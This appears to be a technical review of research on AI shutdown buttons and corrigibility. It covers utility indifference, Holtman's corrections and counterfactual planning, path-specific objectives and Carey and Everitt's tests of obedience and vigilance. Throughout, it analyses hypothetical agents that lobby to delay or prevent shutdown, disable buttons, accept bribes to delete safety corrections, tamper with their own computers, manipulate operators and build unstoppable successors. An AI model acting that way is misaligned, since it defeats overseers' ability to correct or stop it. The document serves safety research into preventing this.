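Let R_N be the normal reward function and R_S the one that applies after a press. For any state x of the world, let V_N(x) be the total discounted R_N reward that an agent with R_N would collect from x onwards, and let V_S(x) be the same for R_S. At the step when the press happens, the agent receives a single extra payment:

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x).

If the factory ran forever, petrol cars would earn 20 per step under R_N, or 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 in total, and electric cars would earn a total of 100 under R_S. The payment is the difference, 100. The agent also earns 100 from the electric cars it then builds, so it gets 200, the same as without a press. In the simulation, the corrected agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars from then on, regardless of its lobbying power.

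The 2015 correction conditions on the button not being pressed, which makes the absence of a press evidence about other events. Holtman's correction starts from the actual state of the world when the button is pressed, so it includes any earlier bad luck. Holtman simulated a version of the coin and the arm with both corrections. The agent could build an arm that would press the button if it lost a gamble, then stake a step's production on that gamble, which yielded 20 cars or none. With the 2015 correction, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was 30 per cent, but with Holtman's it gambled only when the chance was at least 50 per cent. It still ignored the arm, which was free to build and pressed the button after every loss.

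The 2015 formula also fails when the agent is certain of a press, because the formula then conditions on an event of probability zero. In a 2019 paper, Holtman attributed the 2015 failure partly to a different feature, a utility function that sat outside the modelled world where nothing could alter it. In later forum comments, Holtman withdrew some of this and said that Soares and colleagues had used a conditional probability where they needed one of Pearl's counterfactuals.

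Holtman's counterfactual, V_N(x), puts R_N into the agent and leaves the rest of x unchanged, so the button in x is still pressed and anything that reads it still reacts. The later argument about successors depends on this detail.

The correction also makes the agent plan badly for the button press. Holtman let the agent interrupt production to install equipment that would double its output of petrol cars. The agent did so at step 6, immediately before a press it could predict exactly, and never used the equipment. V_N is calculated as if petrol car production continues after the press, which makes the installation look worthwhile.

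### What Holtman proves

The main theorem is that the agent acts exactly like an R_N agent before the press and exactly like an R_S agent afterwards. The behaviour after the press follows because, as in 2015, the payment is by then a constant. At the moment of the press, the total value to the agent is V_S(x) + V_N(x) − V_S(x) = V_N(x). Every future with a press is therefore worth the same to this agent as to an R_N agent, and the behaviour before the press follows by working backwards from there.

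The proof needs three conditions. The agent must always have a best action that leaves its own reward function intact. The rewards must not depend on which function is stored in the agent's computer. And the rest of the world must behave in the same way whichever function is stored there.

Holtman uses an imaginary cat to illustrate how the first condition can fail. The cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied to delay the button press. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the bribe needed to 5,006 cars. But Holtman warns that a very large penalty may lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to guarding its reward function against unlikely dangers, such as giant meteorites.

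The third condition fails if the agent can build a detector that reads the reward function in its computer. Suppose the detector stops electric car production whenever it finds R_S. The computer actually holds the full combined function, so production never stops in reality, but the calculation of V_S assumes that the computer holds R_S. The imagined sabotage lowers V_S, which raises the compensating reward, so the agent gains by building the detector. In the simulation, the agent built the detector and then lobbied for an early button press. Holtman's repair keeps the combined function in the computer during both calculations and changes only how the agent evaluates outcomes, so the detector never finds R_S.

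Under the theorem, the agent will still interfere with the button if R_N itself gives it a reason to, because it acts like an R_N agent. In one test, the corrected agent pressed or disabled the button when this raised that step's output by 1 per cent, and left the button alone when interfering lowered output by 1 per cent. Holtman proposes making tampering physically difficult and choosing an R_N that gives the agent no reason to press or disable the button.

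### The second assembly line

To test whether the agent would build unstoppable successors, Holtman let it build a second petrol line run by a subagent. The line came in two versions at the same price. One stopped when the main agent signaled it, and the other never stopped. The uncorrected agent built the stoppable line because it expected to want petrol production to end after the button press. The corrected agent was indifferent between the two.

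Holtman then added a penalty to R_N. The agent loses 10,000 at any step when V_S is below 5, which means that an R_S agent in its position could achieve almost nothing. The penalty was meant to make the agent look after the equipment it would need after a press. It also led the agent to build the stoppable line, because an R_S agent stuck with an unstoppable petrol line would do very badly, so the penalty applied to that line.

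The penalty protects only what R_S measures. If the subagent builds petrol engines instead of whole cars, R_S doesn't count them, and none of the simulated agents has a reason to make the engine plant stoppable. Here Holtman expects that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of their subagents, because their own plans may change. That is plausible for an agent unsure of its later plans, but the corrected agent plans as though R_N will apply forever. The paper's claim to satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements depends on this expectation.

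### A machine that watches the button

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) presents a design with two subagents, partly to prevent an agent from building successors that resist shutdown. In the discussion, a reader suggested that Holtman had already solved the problem. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that before the shutdown button is pressed, the corrected agent plans as a pure R_N maximiser that expects to remain one, and so has no reason to build successors that stop. A defender of Holtman's paper pointed to its simulation, in which the agent was indifferent without the penalty but built the stoppable line with it, and to a proof that the agent protects R_S. The defender asked for a specific counterexample.

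Wentworth proposed an agent that makes a single choice, at the start. It can build a machine that makes one petrol car per step forever, or one that switches to electric cars at the same rate when the button is pressed. Wentworth claimed that the corrected agent would prefer the machine that ignores the button, but was less sure what the agent would do with the penalty added.

Under the 2019 paper's definitions, only the values at the press matter, because both machines earn the same before then. With the same discount of 0.9, one unit per step forever is worth 10.

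| | Ignores the button | Switches at the press |
|---|---|---|
| V_N, later rewards under R_N | 20 | 10 |
| V_S, later rewards under R_S | −20 | 10 |
| Payment, V_N − V_S | 40 | 0 |
| Total, V_S plus payment | 20 | 10 |

The agent builds the machine that ignores the button, as Wentworth said. If the press comes after six steps, this machine is worth 20 at the start and the obedient one about 14.7. The obedient machine is worth less because the button stays pressed in V_N, so it switches to electric cars, which are worth less under R_N. In Holtman's simulation, the stoppable line waited for a signal from the main agent, which an R_N agent would never send. Both lines therefore made petrol cars forever in V_N, and the agent was indifferent between them. The defender described the simulation correctly, but the simulation did not test a successor that responds directly to the button.

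The same feature can bring back the incentive to lobby. Suppose the obedient machine is already running and the agent can influence the public. The machine makes R_N depend on when the button is pressed, because each step of delay replaces an electric car with a petrol car, which scores higher under R_N. The agent will therefore accept some loss to delay the press. This is consistent with Holtman's theorem, since an R_N agent would do the same.

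With the penalty, the agent instead builds the obedient machine. The machine that ignores the button keeps V_S at −20, so the agent would lose 10,000 at every step forever. With the obedient machine and six steps to go, V_S is about −4, because the coming petrol cars count as losses under R_S. V_S rises above 5 one step before the press, so the penalty applies for only five steps. The agent still loses 10,000 at each of those steps, so if it had a little lobbying power, it would now want an earlier press. Holtman had argued that the penalty gives no reason to lobby because its size does not depend on when the press happens, but its size does depend on this when the machine watches the button.

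Wentworth also suspected a mistake in the proof that the agent protects R_S, perhaps because the payment cancels everything that R_S contributes. The objection does not defeat the proof, but the proof covers only changes to the agent's own reward function. Suppose the agent builds the cars itself, one per step. The payment at the press is 20 − 10 = 10, so an agent that switches to electric cars gets 10 + 10 = 20. If it had earlier rewritten R_S to keep itself making petrol cars, the original R_S would score those cars at −20. The payment would still be 10, because V_S assumes an agent with the original R_S, so the total would be −10. The agent therefore leaves R_S alone. But a bad machine is part of the world and lowers V_S too, so the payment makes up the whole loss. Holtman's proof does not remove this weakness, which Soares and colleagues found in 2015.

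### One diagram for learning and another for planning

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) describes each agent with two causal diagrams. The first, the learning world, represents the world in which the agent really acts. It has nodes for the state of the environment at each step and for each action, and a growing record of the agent's observations. The second, the planning world, is a causal influence diagram that the agent builds inside its computer at every step to choose an action.

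Learned information passes from the first diagram to the second. Let S be the true rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The agent's learning system takes the record of observations and produces a function L that approximates S. The agent then:

1. sets the starting state of the planning world to the current state of the real one;
2. uses L to predict every later state;
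3. finds the policy with the highest expected total reward in the planning world;
4. performs that policy's first action in the real world.

An ordinary agent's planning world is the best forecast it can make, but a counterfactual planner uses a planning world that the designer has deliberately made inaccurate in some respect.

Holtman's agent with safety interlocks has an extra node in the learning world for its operating mode, which is either "go" or "stop". The agent follows the plan in "go" and does nothing in "stop". The mode changes permanently to "stop" if somebody presses the stop button, if the agent has run longer than a set time, or if the expected reward of its best plan exceeds a set limit. This last interlock should halt an agent that is suddenly becoming very powerful.

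The planning world has no mode node. The agent can predict that people will press the button at step 6, but in the planning world the press has no effect on what the agent can do at step 7. The agent keeps making paperclips there after the press, so it gains nothing from blocking it. In reality, the press changes the mode and the agent stops.

In the relay diagram from the first section, this amounts to removing the last arrow on the path. Unlike an intervention on the button, it also removes the incentive to tamper with the wiring. Holtman's design leaves the causes of a button press in place, so the agent can learn from signs of alarm among its operators. But the agent is wrong about its own future, as the 2019 agent was when it installed equipment it would never use.

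A second design changes the arrows in the causal diagram instead of leaving out a node. People can send the agent a new reward function through an input terminal. In an accurate planning world, each step's reward depends on the terminal's signal at that step. Suppose one action makes 10 paperclips and another enters a reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000 whatever happens. An agent planning with this accurate world takes over the terminal, and would fight people for it even with a 1 per cent chance of winning. Holtman redraws the diagram so that the reward at every future step depends on the signal at the start of the plan. The agent then gains nothing by taking over the terminal, so it makes paperclips. When people change the signal, the agent uses the new one for its next plan. Holtman notes that this agent behaves exactly like an earlier one built with a compensating term, but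 that its safety properties can be seen in the diagram without a long proof.

Holtman calls a planning agent indifferent to a node if replacing the node's behaviour with any other leaves the expected utility of the planning world unchanged. The path criterion from the first section also applies here, so the designer can look in the planning diagram for paths from a decision through the node to utility, and delete or reroute their arrows.

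### What the designer writes and what the agent learns

The two diagrams make it possible to say who supplies each part of the model.

| Part | Supplied by |
|---|---|
| Nodes and arrows of both diagrams | designer |
| Reward function | designer |
| Interlock rule, including the test for whether the button is pressed | designer |
| Learning system, and any data or model it starts with | designer |
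| Record of observations | agent, as it runs |
| L, which predicts the next state from the current state and action | agent |
| Estimate of the current state, if the sensors show only part of it | agent |

The designer's planning diagram is very coarse. For the agent with interlocks, a single node at each step stands for the whole environment, including the people, the factory and the physical button. Everything that happens inside that node comes from the learned model L, which may be nearly unreadable. The designer therefore doesn't have to find the button in L, and needs only a working test for a press in the real world.

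The designer's cut removes only what the diagram shows separately, so the button's physical state remains inside the environment node, which lies on a path to reward. Holtman gives the example of an agent that considers threatening people until they help it make paperclips. If L models people accurately, the threats may work better once the agent has blocked access to the button, even though pressing the button can't stop the agent in the planning world. Holtman's remedy is to ensure that the overseers can always reach the button before the agent can block access to it.

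The input terminal has a similar gap, because the agent is indifferent to the signal but not to the metal in the terminal, which it could turn into paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of scrap closer to the factory, where it is easier to get. This works only if the agent learns about this scrap, since the designer can't write it into L directly.

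One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the interlocks reduce its real reward and remove them. Holtman replies that only the planning agent has the reward function, and its world contains no interlocks, while the real agent just carries out the plan. The reply is sound as long as the real computer keeps running the planner that the designer specified, so it matters what the agent can learn about that computer.

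### An agent that learns about its own computer

A learning system could in principle learn to predict the agent's own policy, since the record contains the agent's past actions. Holtman's designs never use such predictions to build the planning world. In that world the action is a free choice, and L only has to predict its consequences.

Facts about the computer can still enter the planning model through L or the estimate of the current state. The agent might observe its own hardware or read the design documents online, and its model of the environment would then include the machine it runs on. The model might even ignore the action the planner is considering and predict what the modelled hardware would do instead. Such a model could fit every past observation, because the real hardware produced all the past actions. It would fail only for actions the agent had never taken in those situations.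 Holtman therefore requires L to be accurate for every combination of state and action, and expects that a preference for simple models and some random exploration will usually achieve this. If they didn't, and the modelled hardware stopped after a button press, L would again contain the path that the designer had removed.

Even an accurate L can give the planning agent a reason to tamper with the real computer. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the number to the computer's input registers, where the reward function reads it. The agent can raise its reward by making paperclips, altering the sensor or writing a larger number into the registers. It is mostly indifferent to the parts between the input and output registers, because its planning world treats the action as given. It might therefore push those parts aside to reach the registers, wrecking the real computer and the interlock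 software.

Holtman proposes several defences. The designer can cap the reward per step, which limits what the agent can gain by tampering, and put alarm sensors around the computer with a penalty for setting them off. If the penalty is 200 times the most that the agent could gain by tampering, even a plan with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the alarm isn't worth trying. The designer can also set up a decoy button that is easier to reach and gives a large reward, with an interlock that stops the agent when it presses the decoy. All of these defences depend on how accurately L represents the sensors and alarms, and Holtman accepts that none of them eliminates the risk.

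Protecting the computer doesn't prevent the agent from building a more capable system elsewhere. The agent would build that system to score well in the planning world, which has no interlocks, so it would have no reason to include any. The limit on expected reward might stop the agent before it finished building the second system, but stopping the agent would not stop a second system that was already running. Holtman's 2019 paper claimed to meet the requirement on subagents, but the 2021 paper describes the general problem of stopping them in an emergency as "still unsolved".

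## 2022: objectives that count only chosen causal paths

Holtman redrew the planning diagram by hand for each new design. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalised this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designers choose which arrows of a causal graph count, and the agent learns to maximise only the effects its actions have along those arrows. Taylor and Olah's objective is a special case, mostly limited to single decisions.

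### Effects along chosen arrows

The method uses a definition from causal statistics. Pearl explained in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) that some practical questions are about what would happen if a single arrow in a causal graph stopped working. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and aspirin changes how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches. Setting everyone's headaches to zero gives the wrong answer, because patients also get headaches for other reasons and will still take aspirin for those. The calculation has to switch off the arrow from drug to headache and leave the other causes of headaches in place.

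To find the effect of changing X from a default value x* to a new value x along chosen arrows only:

1. Work out the value of every variable when X = x*. These are the default values.
2. Choose the arrows to keep.
3. Set X to x and recalculate the other variables in causal order, with the same noise terms. Where an equation takes an input along a kept arrow, use the new value. Where the arrow is not kept, use the default value.
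4. Subtract the default outcome from the new outcome.

Pearl illustrates this with a graph in which X has arrows to Z and W, Z has arrows to W and Y, and W has an arrow to Y. Suppose the equations are z = x, w = z + x and y = z × w. With a default of x* = 1, z = 1, w = 2 and y = 2. Changing x to 2 makes z = 2, w = 4 and y = 8, so the total effect is 6. To isolate the path X → Z → W → Y, we let z rise to 2, compute w from the new z and the old x (so w = 3), and compute y from the new w and the old z. Then y = 1 × 3 = 3, up from 2, so the effect along that path is 1. Holding Z or W fixed could not isolate this effect, because both have to change for it to travel along the path.

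### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues apply this to an agent whose environment contains what they call delicate state, meaning variables that are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence, such as a user's political beliefs. At each step, their graph has the delicate state (Z), the rest of the state (S), the agent's action and a reward. The action, Z and S all have arrows to the next step's Z and S, and the reward can depend on any of them.

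The objective needs four inputs:

- the graph, with its equations;
- the arrows to keep;
- a policy that the agent is assumed to follow at later steps;
- a default action.

Filling in the later policy turns later decisions into ordinary variables, which leaves the agent one decision to make now. An action's score is its path-specific effect on total utility, compared with the default action.

To protect Z, the designers cut the arrows into Z from the current action, from later actions, and from S. The arrows from S have to go because the action could otherwise reach Z by changing S first. Proposition 1 in the paper establishes that the score then reduces to

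score(a) = U(a, Z_default) − U(default action).

The first term is the utility from doing a while Z takes the values it would have had under the default action. The second term is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

The cut graph has no directed path from the action to Z, so by Everitt and colleagues' criterion it permits no instrumental control incentive over Z. The real environment still contains the arrows that the designers cut. But an agent that maximises this score there makes the same choices as an ordinary maximiser would in the cut environment, so the cut graph determines its incentives.

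This answers the 2016 coin objection, in which humans press the button if and only if a coin lands heads. The agent cannot influence the coin, so the button's default value still depends on the toss. The agent can make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, and earn the full 2.5. It also has no reason to build the arm that presses the button after a bad toss, because the arm would be an effect of its own action and the button's default value is its value without the arm.

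### Choosing the default distribution

The choice of default can determine whether we find an effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug appears to do nothing if we hold aspirin at zero, the patient's level without treatment, but it works if we hold aspirin at a normal dose.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of setting the default values of the protected variables.

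| Default | Values assigned to the protected variables | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | those that would follow if a trusted policy chose the actions | a trusted policy and a simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | those given by a rule for how the variables usually change | knowledge of how they change by themselves |
| Fixed state | their present values | a record of the present values, and reason to expect little change |

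They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as rules of thumb. The default must not depend on the current action or on anything the action influences, because that would restore the incentive. It also must not depend on the policy the agent is learning, or the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer apply. Taylor and Olah's objective fails this second condition because it calculates the probability of a press from the agent's own behaviour.

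Several earlier designs use one of these defaults. The recommender that Everitt and colleagues scored on predicted clicks uses a fixed state, because its model of the user's opinions does not change. Holtman's input terminal works in much the same way, because every future reward depends on the signal at the start of the plan.

### Protecting a shutdown button

When the protected variable is a shutdown button, the designers cut the arrow from the action to the button. As Carey and Everitt point out, utility indifference and causal indifference both cut this arrow and keep the later ones, but utility indifference sets the button to "not pressed" by default, while causal indifference gives some weight to both values.

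In the first section's example, where shutting down was worth 5, an ordinary agent gave up 1 of the task's 10 units of utility to block the button and make a press less likely. If the default action is normal behaviour, the objective uses a 50 per cent chance of a press whatever the agent does, so blocking scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 and normal behaviour still scores 7.5. Blocking scores half a point less whatever the reward for shutting down, so the designers no longer need to find the right compensation.

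The default still affects how the agent prepares for a press. Suppose it can give up 0.5 units of task utility to save its work, which raises the value of an orderly shutdown from 5 to 8. If the default is a 50 per cent chance of a press, saving scores 0.5 × 9.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 8.75, against 7.5 for not saving. If the default is fixed at "not pressed", saving scores 9.5 and not saving scores 10, so the agent doesn't save. With these values, it saves its work only if the default gives a press more than a one in seven chance.

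This is awkward for a policy baseline. People seldom need to interrupt a trusted policy, so it will usually imply a low chance of a button press. If the new agent behaves more alarmingly than the trusted policy, people will press the button more often than the agent has planned for. The agent won't resist being shut down, but it may be badly prepared for it.

The designers must also cut every path to the button. Suppose the agent's actions affect how worried the operators are, and worried operators press the button. If the graph has a separate variable for worry and the designers cut only the direct arrow from action to button, a path still runs through worry, so the agent can gain by soothing the operators. Proposition 1 rules this out by cutting every arrow from the rest of the state into the protected variables, provided the graph shows those arrows.

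### What experiments cannot determine

Even with the right graph, the designers may be unable to measure the effect that the objective uses. Pearl noted that experiments could not determine some path-specific effects and left open which ones. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, answered the question for graphs in which the noise terms are independent. Experiments cannot determine the effect of X on Y along the kept arrows if and only if there is some variable W, other than X, with all of the following:

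- a kept path from X to W;
- a kept path from W to Y;
- another path from W to Y that the designers have cut.

They call W a "recanting witness" because the calculation uses one value of W on one path and a different value on another. In the arithmetic example, Z is a recanting witness because it was 2 in the equation for W and 1 in the equation for Y.

An experiment can show how W is distributed when X has its new value and when X has its default value, but it cannot show both values of W for the same case. Avin and colleagues prove that this matters by using two models of a variable R that depends on X and on a noise term with three equally likely values.

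| Noise | Model 1: R if X = 0 | Model 1: R if X = 1 | Model 2: R if X = 0 | Model 2: R if X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, R = 1 with probability 2/3 when X = 0 and 1/3 when X = 1, so no experiment can tell them apart. But changing X always changes R in the first model, and only a third of the time in the second. Avin and colleagues then add an outcome Y that R influences along two paths, one kept and one cut. When X changes from 0 to 1, the path-specific calculation gives Y = 0 a probability of zero in the first model and 1/6 in the second.

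Farquhar and colleagues misstate this condition by adding an extra "no", which implies that the effect cannot be determined when there is no such W. Their example of such a variable in their own graph does fit the 2005 theorem. It is S₁, the unprotected part of the state after one step. The action influences S₁, which influences the reward along kept arrows. In the real environment, S₁ also influences the next step's protected variables, but the designers have cut that arrow. Farquhar and colleagues are therefore correct that experiments alone cannot determine these effects over more than one step. Over a single step, the only cut arrow starts at the action, so there is no recanting witness.

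With a shutdown button, the witness might be damage to the factory. Suppose a careless action causes damage, which immediately lowers the reward and makes people more likely to press the button at the next step. To score the action, the designers need to know how much damage it does and how much the default action would have done on the same occasion. They can't observe both amounts, even if they test each action many times, because only one of the actions can be taken on each occasion.

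A simulator can show what would have happened under a different action by replaying the same random events. Outside a simulator, designers need further assumptions to infer this. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) cites work by Carroll and colleagues, who found assumptions that make it possible to use gradual shifts in users' behaviour to infer what those users would have clicked. Later theory has not removed the basic obstacle. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates path-specific effects in terms that future trials could test, but the reformulation and the original approach still diverge when there is a recanting witness.

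The agent's indifference does not depend on an accurate estimate. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all three of their defaults remove the path from the action to the protected variables, even when they predict those variables badly. A poor estimate can make the agent plan around the wrong values, but it does not give the agent a reason to influence the protected variables.

### The blocked path and the recommender

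Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in two simulations. In the first, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into a river and then take the short route.

The protected variable is the person's position, and its default is where the person is now. An agent that plans as if the person will stay on the path calculates no gain from barging, so it goes the long way. To compare the agents, the experimenters also computed a second score that included a penalty of 11 for barging. None of the agents received this penalty in training.

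| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Reward with barging penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random errors | usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row had a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barged by accident. The person's present position was then "in the river", so the agent took the short way. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage because the agent adapts to changes it did not seek. The same behaviour is less welcome for a shutdown button. If the button broke by accident, an agent with a fixed-state default would treat it as broken in all its later plans. The agent would also have no reason to repair the button, because its objective does not count effects on the button, good or bad.

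The second experiment used a simulated recommendation service from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. A population of neural networks chose which of ten types of article to show to each of ten types of user. Users who clicked visited more often, and all users became more interested in whatever they were shown. The networks learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful. This selection favored networks that made users more predictable.

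The experimenters protected the users' preferences but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They calculated each network's success with preferences set to a default, and tried all three kinds of default. The fixed state was the users' original preferences. The policy baseline simulated how preferences would change if the service recommended articles at random. The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step.

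Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three defaults reduced preference drift by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. They did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, did not affect how loyalty changed, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Preferences still drifted, because even random recommendations led users to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more drift because they repeatedly showed each user the same topics.

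### Stability

The recommender results show why an agent with no incentive to influence a variable may still be unsafe. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to influence the variable, so it makes the agent safe only if the variable can withstand everything else the agent does. A single harmful side effect shows that a variable is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem.

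Some side effects are also systematic. Farquhar and colleagues suppose that the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. A recommender would then radicalise users without gaining anything from the change in their views. Carey and colleagues had similarly warned that the absence of an incentive over one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it. For example, designers might protect the shutdown button but reward the agent for good ratings from its operators. Anything that makes the operators happier with the agent will probably make them slower to press the button, so the agent may behave much as if it wanted to avoid a press.

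A physical button is easier to stabilise than an operator's judgement, since a cover and a sturdy bracket will protect it from most accidents. But an agent that stores crates in the corridor leading to the button has no reason to leave people a way through. Carey's thesis proposes a separate test for such cases, called an impact incentive. The test is met if every best policy for the agent moves the protected variable by more than a set amount from its value under a baseline policy. This covers side effects as well as deliberate influence, though the designers still have to choose the baseline and a distance measure.

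### Helpful influence and the choice of variables

Cutting an arrow also removes the incentive for influence the designers would welcome. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) cut the arrow from the signaller's decision to the other player's in two signalling games. In the first game, a signaller that is occasionally weak can pretend to be strong to avoid an attack. With the arrow cut, it learned to behave honestly, because weak and strong signallers each still received some utility for the action that suited them. In the second, the signaller sees a number that the other player has to guess, and can gain utility only by influencing the guess. With the arrow cut, every policy scored the same, so the signaller learned nothing. A different method, which rejected deceptive policies during training, produced honest reports in both games.

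An agent with a protected shutdown button is in a similar position if it finds a fault in its own plans. Telling the operators might lead them to press the button, but the objective doesn't count that effect. The agent will report the fault only if the report also improves its objective through a causal path the designers kept, or if the default policy for its later actions already includes such reports and something else rewards it for following that policy.

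The designers therefore have to decide which influences to remove, and Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. The designers also need to observe the protected variables at least partly, which is hard when these are beliefs or preferences. If the designers can observe them but the agent cannot, the designers can still calculate the objective for it.

Another difficulty is defining the causal graph and its vertices. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in real settings "it is unclear how to carve up reality". In the recommender simulation, the programmers had written user preferences into the model as a table of numbers. For a real shutdown button, the designers would have to decide whether the protected variables include the operators' worries, the hand on the button and the signal in the wire. Proposition 1 covers only the variables they include.

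## 2023 to 2024: tests of causal indifference and a version with two subagents

A path-specific objective can remove an agent's reason to influence its shutdown button. But people are in control only if they also know when to press the button and pressing it stops everything the agent has started. Carey and Everitt turned these requirements into definitions, which they used to test utility indifference and causal indifference.

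### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In Carey and Everitt's model, the agent decides once before the human's request (the button) and once after it. Shutdown requires all the agent's subagents to stop too. The last variable is the human's utility U, though the agent may be maximising something else. They set neutral utility at zero and call a policy beneficial if expected U is at least zero.

The running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The person may or may not value the conversation. The chatbot can steer the conversation to make the person less likely to end it, and if they try to end it, the chatbot can open a new window and continue.

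Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down with probability 1 under do(button = pressed).
- Vigilance: the human presses the button whenever, given what they can observe, the expected value of U is lower if the agent continues than if it shuts down.
- Caution: the expected value of U would be at least zero if the agent shut down.

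Obedience is defined by an intervention, so it covers presses that would never happen in practice. An agent that talks its operators out of ever pressing the button fails the test if it would have ignored a press, even though it never disobeys an actual one. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker condition, obedience "on distribution", which such an agent passes.

The expectation in the definition of vigilance depends on what the agent will actually do, not on what the human believes it will do. A human whom the agent has tricked into leaving it running is therefore not vigilant. Caution covers the case of an agent that makes itself indispensable, for example by taking over an electricity network that would collapse without it. A vigilant human might leave that agent running because stopping it would be even worse.

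An agent that meets all three conditions is beneficial. Suppose the operator sees a green light half the time and a red light otherwise. Letting the agent continue is worth 6 on green and −10 on red, and shutting it down is worth 0. An agent that always continued would be worth −2 on average. A vigilant operator presses the button on red and an obedient agent stops, so the average is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. Whatever the operator sees, they get at least the value of shutting the agent down, and caution guarantees that this value is not negative on average.

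Carey and Everitt also ask what would happen if the human had different values and used the button accordingly. An agent is "non-obstructive" if the human, with those different values, would still do at least as well as they would by shutting it down. Carey and Everitt consider only changes that leave a vigilant human vigilant, and prove that an agent is non-obstructive if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. To show that obedience is necessary, they take any situation in which the agent might ignore a button press and imagine a human who would suffer an enormous loss from being ignored there.

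An agent does not pass this test just by working out when people would be better off without it and stopping then. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. The chatbot stops whenever it should, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, it would be worth −1 to them, compared with 0 for shutting it down.

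Researchers still disagree about whether obedience should have exceptions. Thorstad asks only that an agent shut down in specified circumstances, and replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request. Carey and Everitt accept that some users will make harmful requests and that designers may have to limit those users' control. By their theorem, an exception leaves some possible human without control, and designers have to weigh that loss of control against the harm the exception prevents.

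The definition concerns behaviour, so evaluators can test whether an agent meets it without looking inside the agent. It applies to an agent together with a particular human, since the same agent might keep one operator vigilant and not another. It also permits a good deal of manipulation. Carey and Everitt's example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human has no reason to press the button as long as the good outweighs the harm.

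### The assumptions behind each algorithm

Carey and Everitt write both kinds of indifference as algorithms. Let R_N be the agent's normal reward and R_S its shutdown reward. Utility indifference pays the agent R_N if the button is not pressed and R_S + f if it is, where f is the correction term from 2015. (The last line of the printed algorithm has R_N + f after a press. This must be a slip, because the agent would then have no reason to stop.) Causal indifference has no correction term. It uses Taylor's 2016 formula with equal weights on the two worlds, and chooses the policy that maximises

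E[R_N | do(button = not pressed)] + E[R_S | do(button = pressed)].

The agent does not need to estimate how likely a press is, and the designers can change the balance by scaling R_S. Carey and Everitt set R_S to −k if anything is still running and to 0 otherwise, and ask when some value of k will make each algorithm produce a shutdown instructable agent. Proposition 16 gives sufficient conditions for utility indifference, and Proposition 17 gives them for causal indifference.

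| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | every policy whose first step is best for R_N given no press keeps the human vigilant | every policy that is best for the causal objective, once k is large enough, keeps the human vigilant |
| Ability to shut down | each of those first steps leaves the agent some way to obey | at least one obedient policy exists |
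| Chance of a press | neither "pressed" nor "not pressed" has probability zero under any policy | no assumption |
| Caution | every policy is cautious | the best policies are cautious |
| Result | caution, vigilance and obedience on distribution | caution, vigilance and full obedience |

Utility indifference needs the assumption about the chance of a press because its formula conditions on both values of the button. The assumption also explains the weaker result, since an agent that learns only from presses that might happen learns nothing about the others, while an agent that plans under do(button = pressed) has to consider a press in every situation.

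The assumptions about the ability to shut down differ more. A utility-indifferent agent chooses its first action as if no press will come, so Proposition 16 has to assume that no action it might choose makes shutdown impossible. A causally indifferent agent also evaluates its first action in a world where the press comes. If that action creates a subagent that can't be stopped, the agent loses k.

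In the 2015 construction project, the utility-indifferent agent built machinery that ignored the button because the correction term offset the penalty. A causally indifferent agent scores machinery that obeys the button at 9.99 + 0 = 9.99 and machinery that ignores it at 10 − 1,000 = −990, so it builds the machinery that obeys.

The agent is fully obedient only if k is large enough to outweigh anything it could gain by disobeying. Suppose R_N always lies between −10 and 10, and every disobedient policy fails to shut down at least 1 per cent of the time. A disobedient policy then scores at most 10 − 0.01k and an obedient one at least −10, so any k above 2,000 is enough. If some disobedient policy fails only once in 10,000 presses, k must exceed 200,000. Penalties this large bring back the old worry that an agent will use vast resources to check that it can still shut down.

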